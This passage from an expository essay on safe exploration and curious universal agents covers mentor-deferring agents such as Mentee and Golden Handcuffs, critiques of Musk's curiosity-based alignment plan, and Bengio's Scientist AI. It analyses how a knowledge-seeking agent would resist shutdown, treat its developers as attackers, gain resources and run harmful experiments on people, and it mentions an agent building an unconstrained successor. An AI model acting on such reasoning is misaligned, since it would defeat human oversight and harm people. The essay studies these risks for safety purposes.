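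Suppose Mentee faces the two levers at step 0 and assigns equal probability to a mentor who always pulls the steady lever and one who always pulls the doubtful one. Mentee learns which mentor it has by watching one pull, which gives 1 bit of information. Half the time it also sees the doubtful lever's outcome, which gives another 0.81 bits, so the expected total is about 1.41 bits. With η = 1, this brings the one-step term to its maximum, so that term alone gives a 50% chance of deferring.

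Mentee has to learn what the mentor would choose to estimate how well the mentor's policy would do. If the mentor turns out to pull only the steady lever, Mentee can learn nothing more by deferring, so it stops doing so.

Cohen and colleagues prove two things about Mentee, each with probability 1:

β → 0 as t → ∞

lim inf [V(Mentee, μ | h(t)) − V(mentor, μ | h(t))] ≥ 0 as t → ∞

The agent asks for help less and less, and it does at least as well as its mentor in the long run, possibly better. The proofs require a bounded effective horizon, priors of finite entropy over both environments and mentors, and classes that contain the true environment and the mentor's actual policy.

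The first proof uses Inq's argument that only a finite amount of information can be gained, with the entropies of the two priors added together. The second works because Mentee's predictions become accurate for both the mentor's policy and its own, so it can't keep choosing a policy noticeably worse than the mentor's.

The guarantee is much weaker than asymptotic optimality. If the mentor always pulls the steady lever, the agent meets the guarantee with a value of 0.5, even in ν₅₀₀₀, where it could get 1. Cohen and colleagues know of no guarantee of intermediate strength for general computable environments that doesn't also doom the agent.

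### A maze with traps

Catt tested Mentee in AIXIjs, in a 10 × 10 maze with dispensers and traps. Each tile had a 20% chance of being a dispenser, which gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75, and a 20% chance of being a trap, which gave a reward of −30 forever. The dispensers were at least five moves from the start. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. The agents used 1,200 simulations per decision, twice as many as in the earlier tests.

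Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than BayesExp, Inq, Thompson sampling and the mentor itself. The three asymptotically optimal agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% (± 2.5 percentage points) of its steps. Its tendency to defer faded slowly, perhaps partly because it had so much to learn about the mentor. Mentee considered 15 possible habits of movement for each tile, which gives 15¹⁰⁰ possible mentors and a prior entropy of about 390 bits.

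The result illustrates the theory well, but the test favoured Mentee. The mentor knew every trap, and Mentee's model could represent the mentor's policy. The traps also made Mentee cautious when it acted for itself. It initially gave each tile a 1 in 4 chance of being a trap, so stepping onto an unknown tile had an expected immediate reward of about −7.3. A reward-seeker with these beliefs has good reason to stay on tiles it has seen the mentor use. A plain Bayesian agent with no mentor would have been a useful comparison, and it would probably have stayed near its starting point and collected nothing.

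### What depends on trusting the mentor

The safety of Mentee's exploration depends on the mentor. Cohen and colleagues say there is no point in leaving exploration to a mentor who might cause the accident people fear, so an agent that flies aircraft should have a pilot as its mentor, and one that performs surgery should have a surgeon.

The mentor doesn't need to recognize every danger. An alternative is to have a human overseer watch the agent and block dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues think this is better if the overseer can reliably spot those actions, because it interferes less. But they expect that in complex environments a mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, without being able to recognize the danger when someone else starts it.

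Even a perfect mentor makes only the exploration safe. Cohen and colleagues state that Mentee could still destroy itself while exploiting if it generalizes badly. It can also run its own experiments then, whenever they seem likely to increase its reward, just as a Bayes-optimal agent tries the doubtful lever early on.

Mentee's second guarantee would still hold after the accident, because it compares the agent with what the mentor could achieve from the agent's present position, and at the bottom of the cliff the mentor could do no better. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of both asymptotic optimality and Mentee's guarantee in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. They add that an agent facing two unknown actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, can't be sure of choosing correctly without prior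 knowledge or help.

### Later agents that ask for help

An agent that seldom asks for help may fail to ask when it matters. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at each step and tries to maximize the product of these probabilities. This goal is far more demanding than keeping the average error low. An agent with a 1% risk of catastrophe at each of 10,000 steps has about a 2 in 10⁴⁴ chance of avoiding it throughout. The paper proves that in the worst case any algorithm either asks the mentor constantly or is nearly guaranteed to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid it with certainty.

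They avoid this result by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn, and that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Their algorithm asks for help in unfamiliar situations. Its total excess risk and rate of asking both go to zero as the number of steps grows.

The 2025 paper extends this approach to agents that also want reward. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same initial state, so an early fall counts against the agent for the rest of the run. The average loss per step still goes to zero, and so does the rate at which the agent asks for help. Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) had already shown something similar for worlds with finitely many states, by letting a mentor reveal which actions are safe. Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states, but learning is slow if it takes many numbers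 to describe a situation. If it takes n numbers, their bound on the total loss over T steps grows with T to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2). After a million steps, ignoring constants, the bound on the average loss per step is 3% for n = 1 and 53% for n = 10.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes the closest successor to Mentee, an agent designed to avoid the unknown. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a reward of −L, where L is large. The agent hands control to a mentor if its expected value falls to −1 or below. It also does so at random, with a probability that decreases on a fixed schedule, and it doesn't calculate information gain.

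Its safety theorem reverses the Try Everything argument. The agent's class contains worlds that match everything so far until some event first happens, then give a reward of −L forever. If a 10-bit program can recognize the event, such worlds have a combined weight of roughly 1/1,024 when it first happens. With L = 4,096, the agent's value would be at most about 1 − 4,097/1,024, or −3, ignoring a constant in the exponent. The reward-seeking part plans ahead and acts only when its value is above −1, so it never causes the event. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, if L is large enough for the event's complexity, the agent never causes the event before a mentor does. Mentee has no comparable guarantee.

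This approach requires a great deal of supervision. The theory limits the expected number of safety handovers to L/(1 − γ) · ln(1/w(μ)). With a discount factor of 0.9 and a true world of 100 bits, the limit is about 2.8 million steps for L = 4,096. An event that takes 100 bits to describe would need an L of around 10³⁰, which raises the limit to almost 10³³ steps. The random handovers add more supervision, taking up about 19% of the agent's time at step one million and about 3% at step one billion.

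The agent is guaranteed to match its best mentor at almost all steps, though still only from its current position. The number of exceptions in the first T steps grows little faster than T^(2/3). Because the agent treats every simple novelty as a threat, it also avoids good events that no mentor has ever caused, including any achievement beyond its mentors' abilities. The mentors must be safe even when they take over partway through something another policy began.

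Ebtekar and Cohen point out another gap. The agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

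## Would a purely curious superintelligence be safe?

Mentee and its successors leave dangerous experiments to a trusted mentor. Elon Musk has proposed that a machine's own curiosity could protect people instead. In July 2023 he launched xAI, a company that aims to build an artificial general intelligence that tries to understand the universe. He said at the time that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking", because a superintelligence would find humanity "much more interesting than not humanity" (Shin, 2023, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.*). He added that all the planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system together are probably less interesting than people.

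Musk did not define curiosity. KL-KSA, the agent that values only information gain, is one precise version of it. We can use its definition to check arguments that otherwise depend on what people find interesting.

### The case for a curious machine

Musk's main reason for not programming morality into a machine is that someone would have to decide "whose morality" it is. Scott Alexander quotes the remark in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. A company that writes its own values into a very powerful machine imposes them on everyone else, and those values may be wrong. Musk also worried about the "Waluigi effect", named after the video-game character who is Luigi's opposite. This is the idea that a machine trained to have one trait also learns the opposite trait, and a small disturbance can flip it. He claimed only that curiosity was the best solution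 he could come up with. He would have preferred to pause AI development but thought that unrealistic.

The theory of knowledge-seeking agents adds to his case. An agent that wants to learn has a reason not to destroy something it doesn't yet understand, especially something it can't recreate. KL-KSA accounts for the information it would lose when it plans. It also has no reward signal, so it lacks a reward-seeking agent's motive to take control of rewards from the people who provide them, and it can't fake knowledge as easily as a reward-seeker can fake rewards.

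Ring and Orseau come close to Musk's intuition when they write that the knowledge-seeker is interested in every part of its environment, and especially in the more complex world outside the delusion box. Orseau told MIRI that the agent for stochastic worlds seemed unlikely to spend too long on one source of information. He called it "not a monomaniac agent" because it might explore elsewhere and come back later. Such an agent probably wouldn't stop studying humanity after a single experiment. But Ring and Orseau recommend the agent because it behaves as designed, and the design includes nothing about people. Neither source claims that it would treat them well.

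### What Musk has said since

Musk presented xAI's chatbot Grok 4 in July 2025. *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* (Hetzner, 2025) reports that Musk thought AI would most likely be good for humanity. He had also somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be, since he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. In Hetzner's account, Musk did not repeat the argument from curiosity.

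Musk returned to it in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. Musk now says that people won't be in control of something vastly more intelligent than they are, but that they can try to give it the right values. xAI's mission is still to understand the universe, and Musk thinks other good outcomes follow from it. Understanding requires intelligence and, he believes, consciousness, so an AI with this mission would spread both. He also thinks it would be curious about where humanity will go, so humanity would continue to expand, and that it would find robots less interesting than people because robots are all the same.

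Musk also said that he would certainly tell Grok not to forget to expand human consciousness. This seems to change the proposal significantly, because the instruction is needed only if curiosity doesn't already imply caring about human consciousness. In that case, Musk is giving the machine a moral value that he has chosen, which is what he objected to in 2023.

Mowshowitz argues that the mission doesn't require people if any mind can do the understanding, and that the question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer if humanity goes nowhere. He also points out that a machine that maximizes interest would compare people with everything else it could make or do with the same resources, so being more interesting than rocks isn't enough. If it found identical robots boring, it could make varied ones.

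The interview also touched on physicists who worked for the Nazis. Musk said that people stuck in a system they can't escape will do physics within it. Mowshowitz took this as a bad sign for xAI's approach to safety. The example shows that someone can be rigorous about the truth in physics and still let others use the results for terrible purposes.

Rob Bensinger, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, rejects the assumption that humanity's only chance is for AI to decide that people are worth keeping. He thinks people can still call for an international ban on developing superintelligent AI.

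### Fruit flies, and a goal that nobody can install

Alexander is more sympathetic to the idea than most of its critics. He agrees that programming one culture's morality into an AI feels creepy, and he thinks understanding the universe would be an admirable goal for an AI, as long as it isn't the whole plan. But he objects that scientists who are curious about fruit flies don't usually treat them well.

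A curious AI might find human suffering more interesting than human happiness, or it might make half of humanity flourish and keep the other half miserable as a control group. Even if happy people interested it, it would eventually learn enough about them. Alexander mentions scientists who built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, then went back to testing how long rats struggle before they drown. He predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, destroy their bodies and run simplified simulations of them. It would then lose interest in intelligent life and take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator. He admits this is "a bit overdramatic".

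Alexander also argues that nobody knows how to make an AI maximally curious. Developers train AI systems by rewarding some behaviour and punishing other behaviour, and many different goals would lead to the same behaviour during training. A system that explores jungles and sends probes to distant moons could have the goal of knowing the position of every atom in the solar system. It might then eventually destroy the solar system, because it would know everything about the empty space that was left. If it were curious only about things that already exist, it might stop people from having children. If it valued complexity in the sense of information theory, it might replace people with random noise. Alexander suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity would be best satisfied by something people find boring.

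Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders. Such an AI is useful now, so developers get practice with it before the stakes are high. They could also ask it to help make later systems safe, whereas a curious AI might prefer to study insects. Musk could order an obedient AI to be curious and, if it started dissecting people, order it to stop. An AI whose only goal is curiosity would have no reason to obey him. Alexander concludes that Musk is still choosing the machine's goal, but in a way that he can't take back. Obedience is risky because the wrong person may give the orders. Alexander hopes that many people will have AIs with different orders, so that no single person's goals decide the future.

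Alexander sees little evidence for the Waluigi effect. OpenAI trained ChatGPT hard not to praise Nazis, and in his experience it refuses to. If the effect were real, it would also apply to training for curiosity, and might produce a machine that prefers boring rocks to people.

xAI's own chatbot shows how hard it is to control what a system does. Hetzner reports that the day before the Grok 4 presentation, Grok attacked Jews and repeatedly called itself "MechaHitler" on X, and xAI had to remove posts. This is not evidence about curiosity, because nobody claims that Grok was a pure curiosity-seeker. It does show that xAI could not yet reliably prevent its system from doing things the company didn't want. In the 2026 interview, Musk suggested using interpretability, which means examining a model's internal workings, to trace the causes of its mistakes. This would help with Alexander's problem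 if developers could use it to identify a system's goals, but whether they could do so for a superintelligence is unknown.

A developer who could install any goal would still have to decide which kind of curiosity to install. Human curiosity depends on taste, and most people would rather read about a murder than about the crystal structure of feldspar. To build an AI with humanlike curiosity, the developer would have to choose whose sense of what is interesting to copy, just as they would have to choose whose morality to copy in a moral AI. KL-KSA doesn't depend on anyone's taste, but someone has to choose its prior, which determines which observations are informative.

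### What KL-KSA would find interesting about people

Some of these objections don't apply to KL-KSA. Noise would distract Shannon-KSA, but KL-KSA loses interest in a source once it knows the source is random. It also wouldn't empty the solar system to know everything about it, because that would leave it less to learn from. Mowshowitz's point that humanity's future is easiest to predict if humanity is extinct applies to an agent that wants to predict well, such as Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025), a paper on agents that are smaller than their world, notes that minimizing free energy, the principle behind active inference, also favours highly predictable states. KL-KSA has the opposite preference because it gains nothing from what it can already predict.

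KL-KSA wouldn't run Alexander's simulations either, because an agent with unlimited computing power already knows what a program will output. A real machine wouldn't know the output in advance, so it might well run them.

KL-KSA's interest in people would depend on how much it could learn from them about which environment it is in, and not on how complex or lively they are. Suppose that it wants to know what share of people would behave in a certain way, and that it initially considers every share equally likely. If it treats each person as an independent draw, the expected information from observing n people is approximately

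½ · log₂ n − 0.6 bits

Studying the first 1,000 people would give the superintelligence about 4.4 bits of information. Studying all eight billion would give it 15.8 bits, so the others would add about 11.5 bits in total, or just over a billionth of a bit each on average. Each doubling of the number of people studied adds about half a bit.

There are countless questions to ask about people, and human societies keep changing, so people's total value to the agent could be large, depending on its prior. If the agent treats the differences between individuals as chance and already knows the probabilities, it learns nothing from meeting another person, just as it learned nothing from tossing another coin from a machine it understood. If its prior gives each person unknown properties that are part of the laws of the world, every person is a new source of information. But the same would be true of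 pebbles if the prior gave each of them unknown properties, and there are more pebbles than people. This is a version of Alexander's worry about boring things that satisfy a formal definition.

### Nothing in the measure counts harm

The information gain from an experiment doesn't depend on what happens to its subjects. Suppose, in an invented example with the same arithmetic as the bent coin, that KL-KSA gives equal weight to two explanations of why people who live alone are often ill. Either living alone makes them ill, or people who are becoming ill withdraw from others. Both explanations predict the same observations if the agent only watches, so watching a million people gives it zero bits about which is correct.

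Suppose the agent locks a randomly chosen person up alone. If isolation causes illness, the person becomes ill with probability 0.9, and if it doesn't, with probability 0.1. The expected information gain is 0.531 bits. The agent would learn just as much from a volunteer, so it would have no preference between a volunteer and a prisoner. If it could learn 0.54 bits by isolating a prisoner for longer, it would choose the prisoner.

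Experiments can often distinguish between two causal explanations when observation can't. This supports Mowshowitz's doubt that leaving people alone would be the best way to extract interest from them. Human scientists have the same incentive to experiment, but conscience, ethics committees and the law restrain them. A purely curious agent would care about such restraints only if they affected how much it could learn. It might treat people well if frightened people gave it worse data, but it would stop when that was no longer true.

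Suppose an experiment would wipe out humanity but teach the agent 1 bit that it can't get in any other way, and the agent would lose only what it could still have learned from people. This is the sealed room example with humanity in place of the outside world. The agent waits as long as it learns more than 1 − γ bits per step from people, where γ is the discount factor. Under the assumptions of the convergence theorem, it will eventually run the experiment with probability 1, unless the experiment becomes unavailable or loses its value.

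So Musk's claim that a curious AI would preserve humanity is false for KL-KSA if an experiment of this kind exists. Whether one exists is conjecture. A defender of the proposal could reasonably say that a superintelligence could find a harmless way to answer almost any question, and that it would have plenty of matter to experiment on elsewhere, such as Jupiter. That makes extinction less likely, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to prefer the harmless way when a harmful one is quicker. The theorem also applies to experiments that would hurt people without causing extinction, which are much easier to imagine.

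### Why it would resist being switched off

KL-KSA can't learn anything after it has been switched off for good. An off switch is therefore a trap from its point of view, and the foresight that makes it avoid known traps also gives it a reason to avoid being switched off. Suppose it expects to learn V more bits if it keeps running, and there is a probability p that people will switch it off unless it does something to prevent this. If prevention costs c bits of information, it will prevent the shutdown if

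p · V > c

The product p · V makes a knowledge-seeker both cautious about experiments that could destroy its code and resistant to shutdown. As V shrinks, the agent would give up less to avoid a shutdown, but it might be able to prevent one without giving up anything.

Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent also values survival only as a means to knowledge, but they argue, without a formal proof, that it "must still prevent the environment from modifying it". In their model, the environment includes everyone outside the agent, including engineers trying to correct a mistake. Orseau also told MIRI that future general AIs would probably face a huge number of attempts to crack or modify them, and that they should be well aware that their code and memory aren't safe. This is sensible advice against hackers, but an agent that follows it could treat its developers as attackers too.

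KL-KSA would lose nothing from being paused if it expected people to switch it back on and nothing to be lost in the meantime, because the theory counts time in steps of interaction. It might also accept a change to its code if people offered enough information in return, as in the Simpleton Gambit. People could in principle bargain with it this way, as long as it couldn't get the information more easily by taking it.

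### Resources, patience and a limited appetite

KL-KSA has a reason to acquire resources, too. If one situation offers every plan that another does and more, its best plan is at least as informative, because the agent takes the maximum over a larger set. More laboratories, computers and money would add plans. The agent would prefer to have these resources if it could learn more from any of the new plans than from its current best one, though it has to spend time acquiring them.

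Suppose the agent can learn r bits per step with its present equipment, or spend d steps building something, learn nothing while it does so, and then learn R bits per step. If neither rate declined, it would build if

R/r > 1/γᵈ

The table shows how this changes with the discount factor. Its second column gives the condition from the previous example, where an experiment yields 1 bit of information and wipes out humanity.

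| Discount factor | It wipes out humanity for 1 bit once people yield less than | It spends 100 steps on building if its learning rate then rises by a factor of more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 bits per step | 37,600 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 bits per step | 2.7 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 bits per step | 1.1 |

A short-sighted agent wouldn't pursue a long project to take over the world's resources, but it also wouldn't care much about what humanity might do in the distant future, which is what Musk expects a curious AI to care about. A patient agent would preserve people for longer, but it would be much more willing to spend time gaining power. No discount factor removes both dangers, and a low one gives little protection if the agent needs only a few steps to do something terrible.

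The limit on total information doesn't make the agent safe. With a prior of finite entropy, KL-KSA expects to learn only a finite amount over its whole life, whereas a reward-seeker always has more reward to get. But KL-KSA only compares plans with each other, so it would make exactly the same choices if every information gain were a million times smaller. A tiny gain would be enough to justify a great deal of harm, because nothing in its utility weighs against the harm.

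The limit would matter if the agent had other goals that competed with curiosity. Cohen and colleagues designed Inq, for example, so that its probability of exploring goes to zero with the expected information gain, and it then acts for reward. KL-KSA has no other goal. In the AIXIjs maze, it wandered at random when it had nothing left to learn. A superintelligence with no preference between its possible actions might do nothing harmful, but there would be no reason to expect it to be careful. It may never get to that point in the class of all computable environments, since some doubt about the distant future always remains. It would then have answered the easy questions and would be looking for information in things that nobody had tried.

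### Does curiosity itself amount to seeking power?

In these arguments, power is useful to a curious agent because it helps the agent learn. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, make the stronger claim that universal agents seek power as a direct result of their curiosity, even when it brings no advantage in reward. They add that this concern applies even to an AI scientist that pursues the truth "purely out of intellectual curiosity".

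Their argument uses empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over its future. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005. It is the largest possible mutual information between the agent's next few actions and the situation they lead to:

empowerment = max I(actions; future), over all ways of choosing the actions

An agent that can open four doors, each leading to a different place, has an empowerment of 2 bits. In a room with no doors, nothing it does makes a difference, so its empowerment is 0.

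Empowerment is hard to calculate in large environments, so researchers often use an estimate called variational empowerment, in which a second distribution guesses which actions led to a given future. Hayashi and Takahashi apply this to Self-AIXI, an agent that Catt, Hutter and others introduced in 2023. Self-AIXI doesn't search through all its possible future actions. It predicts its own behaviour with ζ, a weighted mixture of policies, and picks the action with the highest estimated value. Hayashi and Takahashi add a term for the difference between ζ and the optimal policy, π*, and obtain

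variational empowerment = empowerment − KL(π*, ζ), with the divergence added up over the steps

They say that as Self-AIXI learns, ζ approaches π* and the divergence goes to zero. They conclude that variational empowerment is then at its maximum, and that the agent therefore seeks situations where it has a lot of control.

The last step does not follow. When the divergence goes to zero, variational empowerment equals empowerment, but empowerment itself may be small. The formula maximizes over the guessing distribution, not over the situations the agent could choose to be in, so reaching the maximum makes the estimate of empowerment accurate without increasing empowerment.

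Suppose an agent can stay in a room with no doors for a reward of 1 per step, or in a room with four doors for 0.5. If no reward elsewhere exceeds 1, the optimal policy is to stay in the first room. An agent that has learned this policy perfectly has a divergence of zero, as the argument requires, but its empowerment is also zero.

There are problems with earlier steps as well:

- The theorem they rely on says that Self-AIXI's value approaches AIXI's. Two agents can get the same value from different actions. If two levers both pay 1/2, one agent can always pull the left one and the other the right one, and the divergence between their policies is infinite.
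- Their symbol p stands both for the way of choosing actions that maximizes mutual information and for the optimal policy. These are usually different. In a deterministic world, an optimal policy that never varies its actions has zero mutual information with the future, however many doors there are.
- Their rule for choosing actions subtracts λ · ln(π*/ζ), with λ positive. This lowers the score of an action that π* favours more than ζ does, which is the opposite of the intended effect. One passage in their appendix makes λ negative, which would fix the sign.

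Even if the proof worked, it would be about an agent that seeks reward. Applying it to a curious scientist requires treating curiosity and empowerment as the same quantity, which they aren't. In *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, KL-KSA's objective is a mutual information, like empowerment, but it relates observations to the unknown environment, whereas empowerment relates actions to their results. A panel of 1,024 buttons with known, distinct effects gives an agent 10 bits of empowerment but no information gain. A telescope that the agent can't move may give it a lot of information about a star but no empowerment. *The World Is Bigger!* also lists the two as separate drives.

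Hayashi and Takahashi illustrate their claim with a choice between a region where the agent has many actions and only partial knowledge, and one where it has fewer actions and less information. The example doesn't separate the two drives, because the agent could prefer the first region for either reason. They call their results primarily conceptual and present no experiments.

The warning about a curious AI scientist may still be right, but the better argument for it is that power helps an agent learn. Unlike an agent that wanted empowerment for its own sake, KL-KSA would ignore the panel of 1,024 buttons unless it could use them to discover something. How much power it would seek depends on how much it could learn from having that power and how long it would take to get it.

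### Understanding without acting

Yoshua Bengio also wants an AI that tries to understand the world without acting on its curiosity. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) argues that it is dangerous for AI companies to build general-purpose agents that can plan and pursue goals on their own. It proposes a non-agentic "Scientist AI" as a foundation for safe superintelligence. In his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), Bengio listed self-preservation, deception and loss of human control among the risks of agents. He suggested using Scientist AIs to monitor agents and act as guardrails, and called for regulation.

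A Scientist AI would be closer to Solomonoff induction, which only predicts, than to the knowledge-seeking agent that Orseau proposed. KL-KSA resists shutdown, gathers resources and experiments on people because its utility depends on what it will learn later. A system that only answers questions, and has no preference about what it observes next, has no motive to do these things.

In the example of people who live alone, such a system could calculate that watching more people would give 0 bits about the cause of their illness and that isolating one at random would give 0.531 bits. KL-KSA would use these numbers to choose its next action. A Scientist AI would report them, and people would decide whether the answer was worth the harm, or look for volunteers. The Scientist AI would learn more slowly because it would have to wait for someone to run the experiments.

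This separation is easy to undo. If a laboratory asked the system at every step which experiment would be most informative and automatically ran it, the laboratory and the system together would behave much like a KL-KSA that looks only one step ahead, even if the system had no goals of its own. A guardrail would have to evaluate the harm an experiment might do as well as what it would reveal, so someone would have to decide what counts as harm. This brings back Musk's question of whose morality to use, although people could change their answer more easily than they could change the goal of a superintelligent agent.

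Developers also have not shown that they can build a very capable system without goals. Alexander's argument about training applies here too. A system trained to give accurate explanations might have learned to pursue something else that produces accurate explanations during training. It might then choose its answers for their effect on people, and the people who carry out its experiments would be acting on its behalf.
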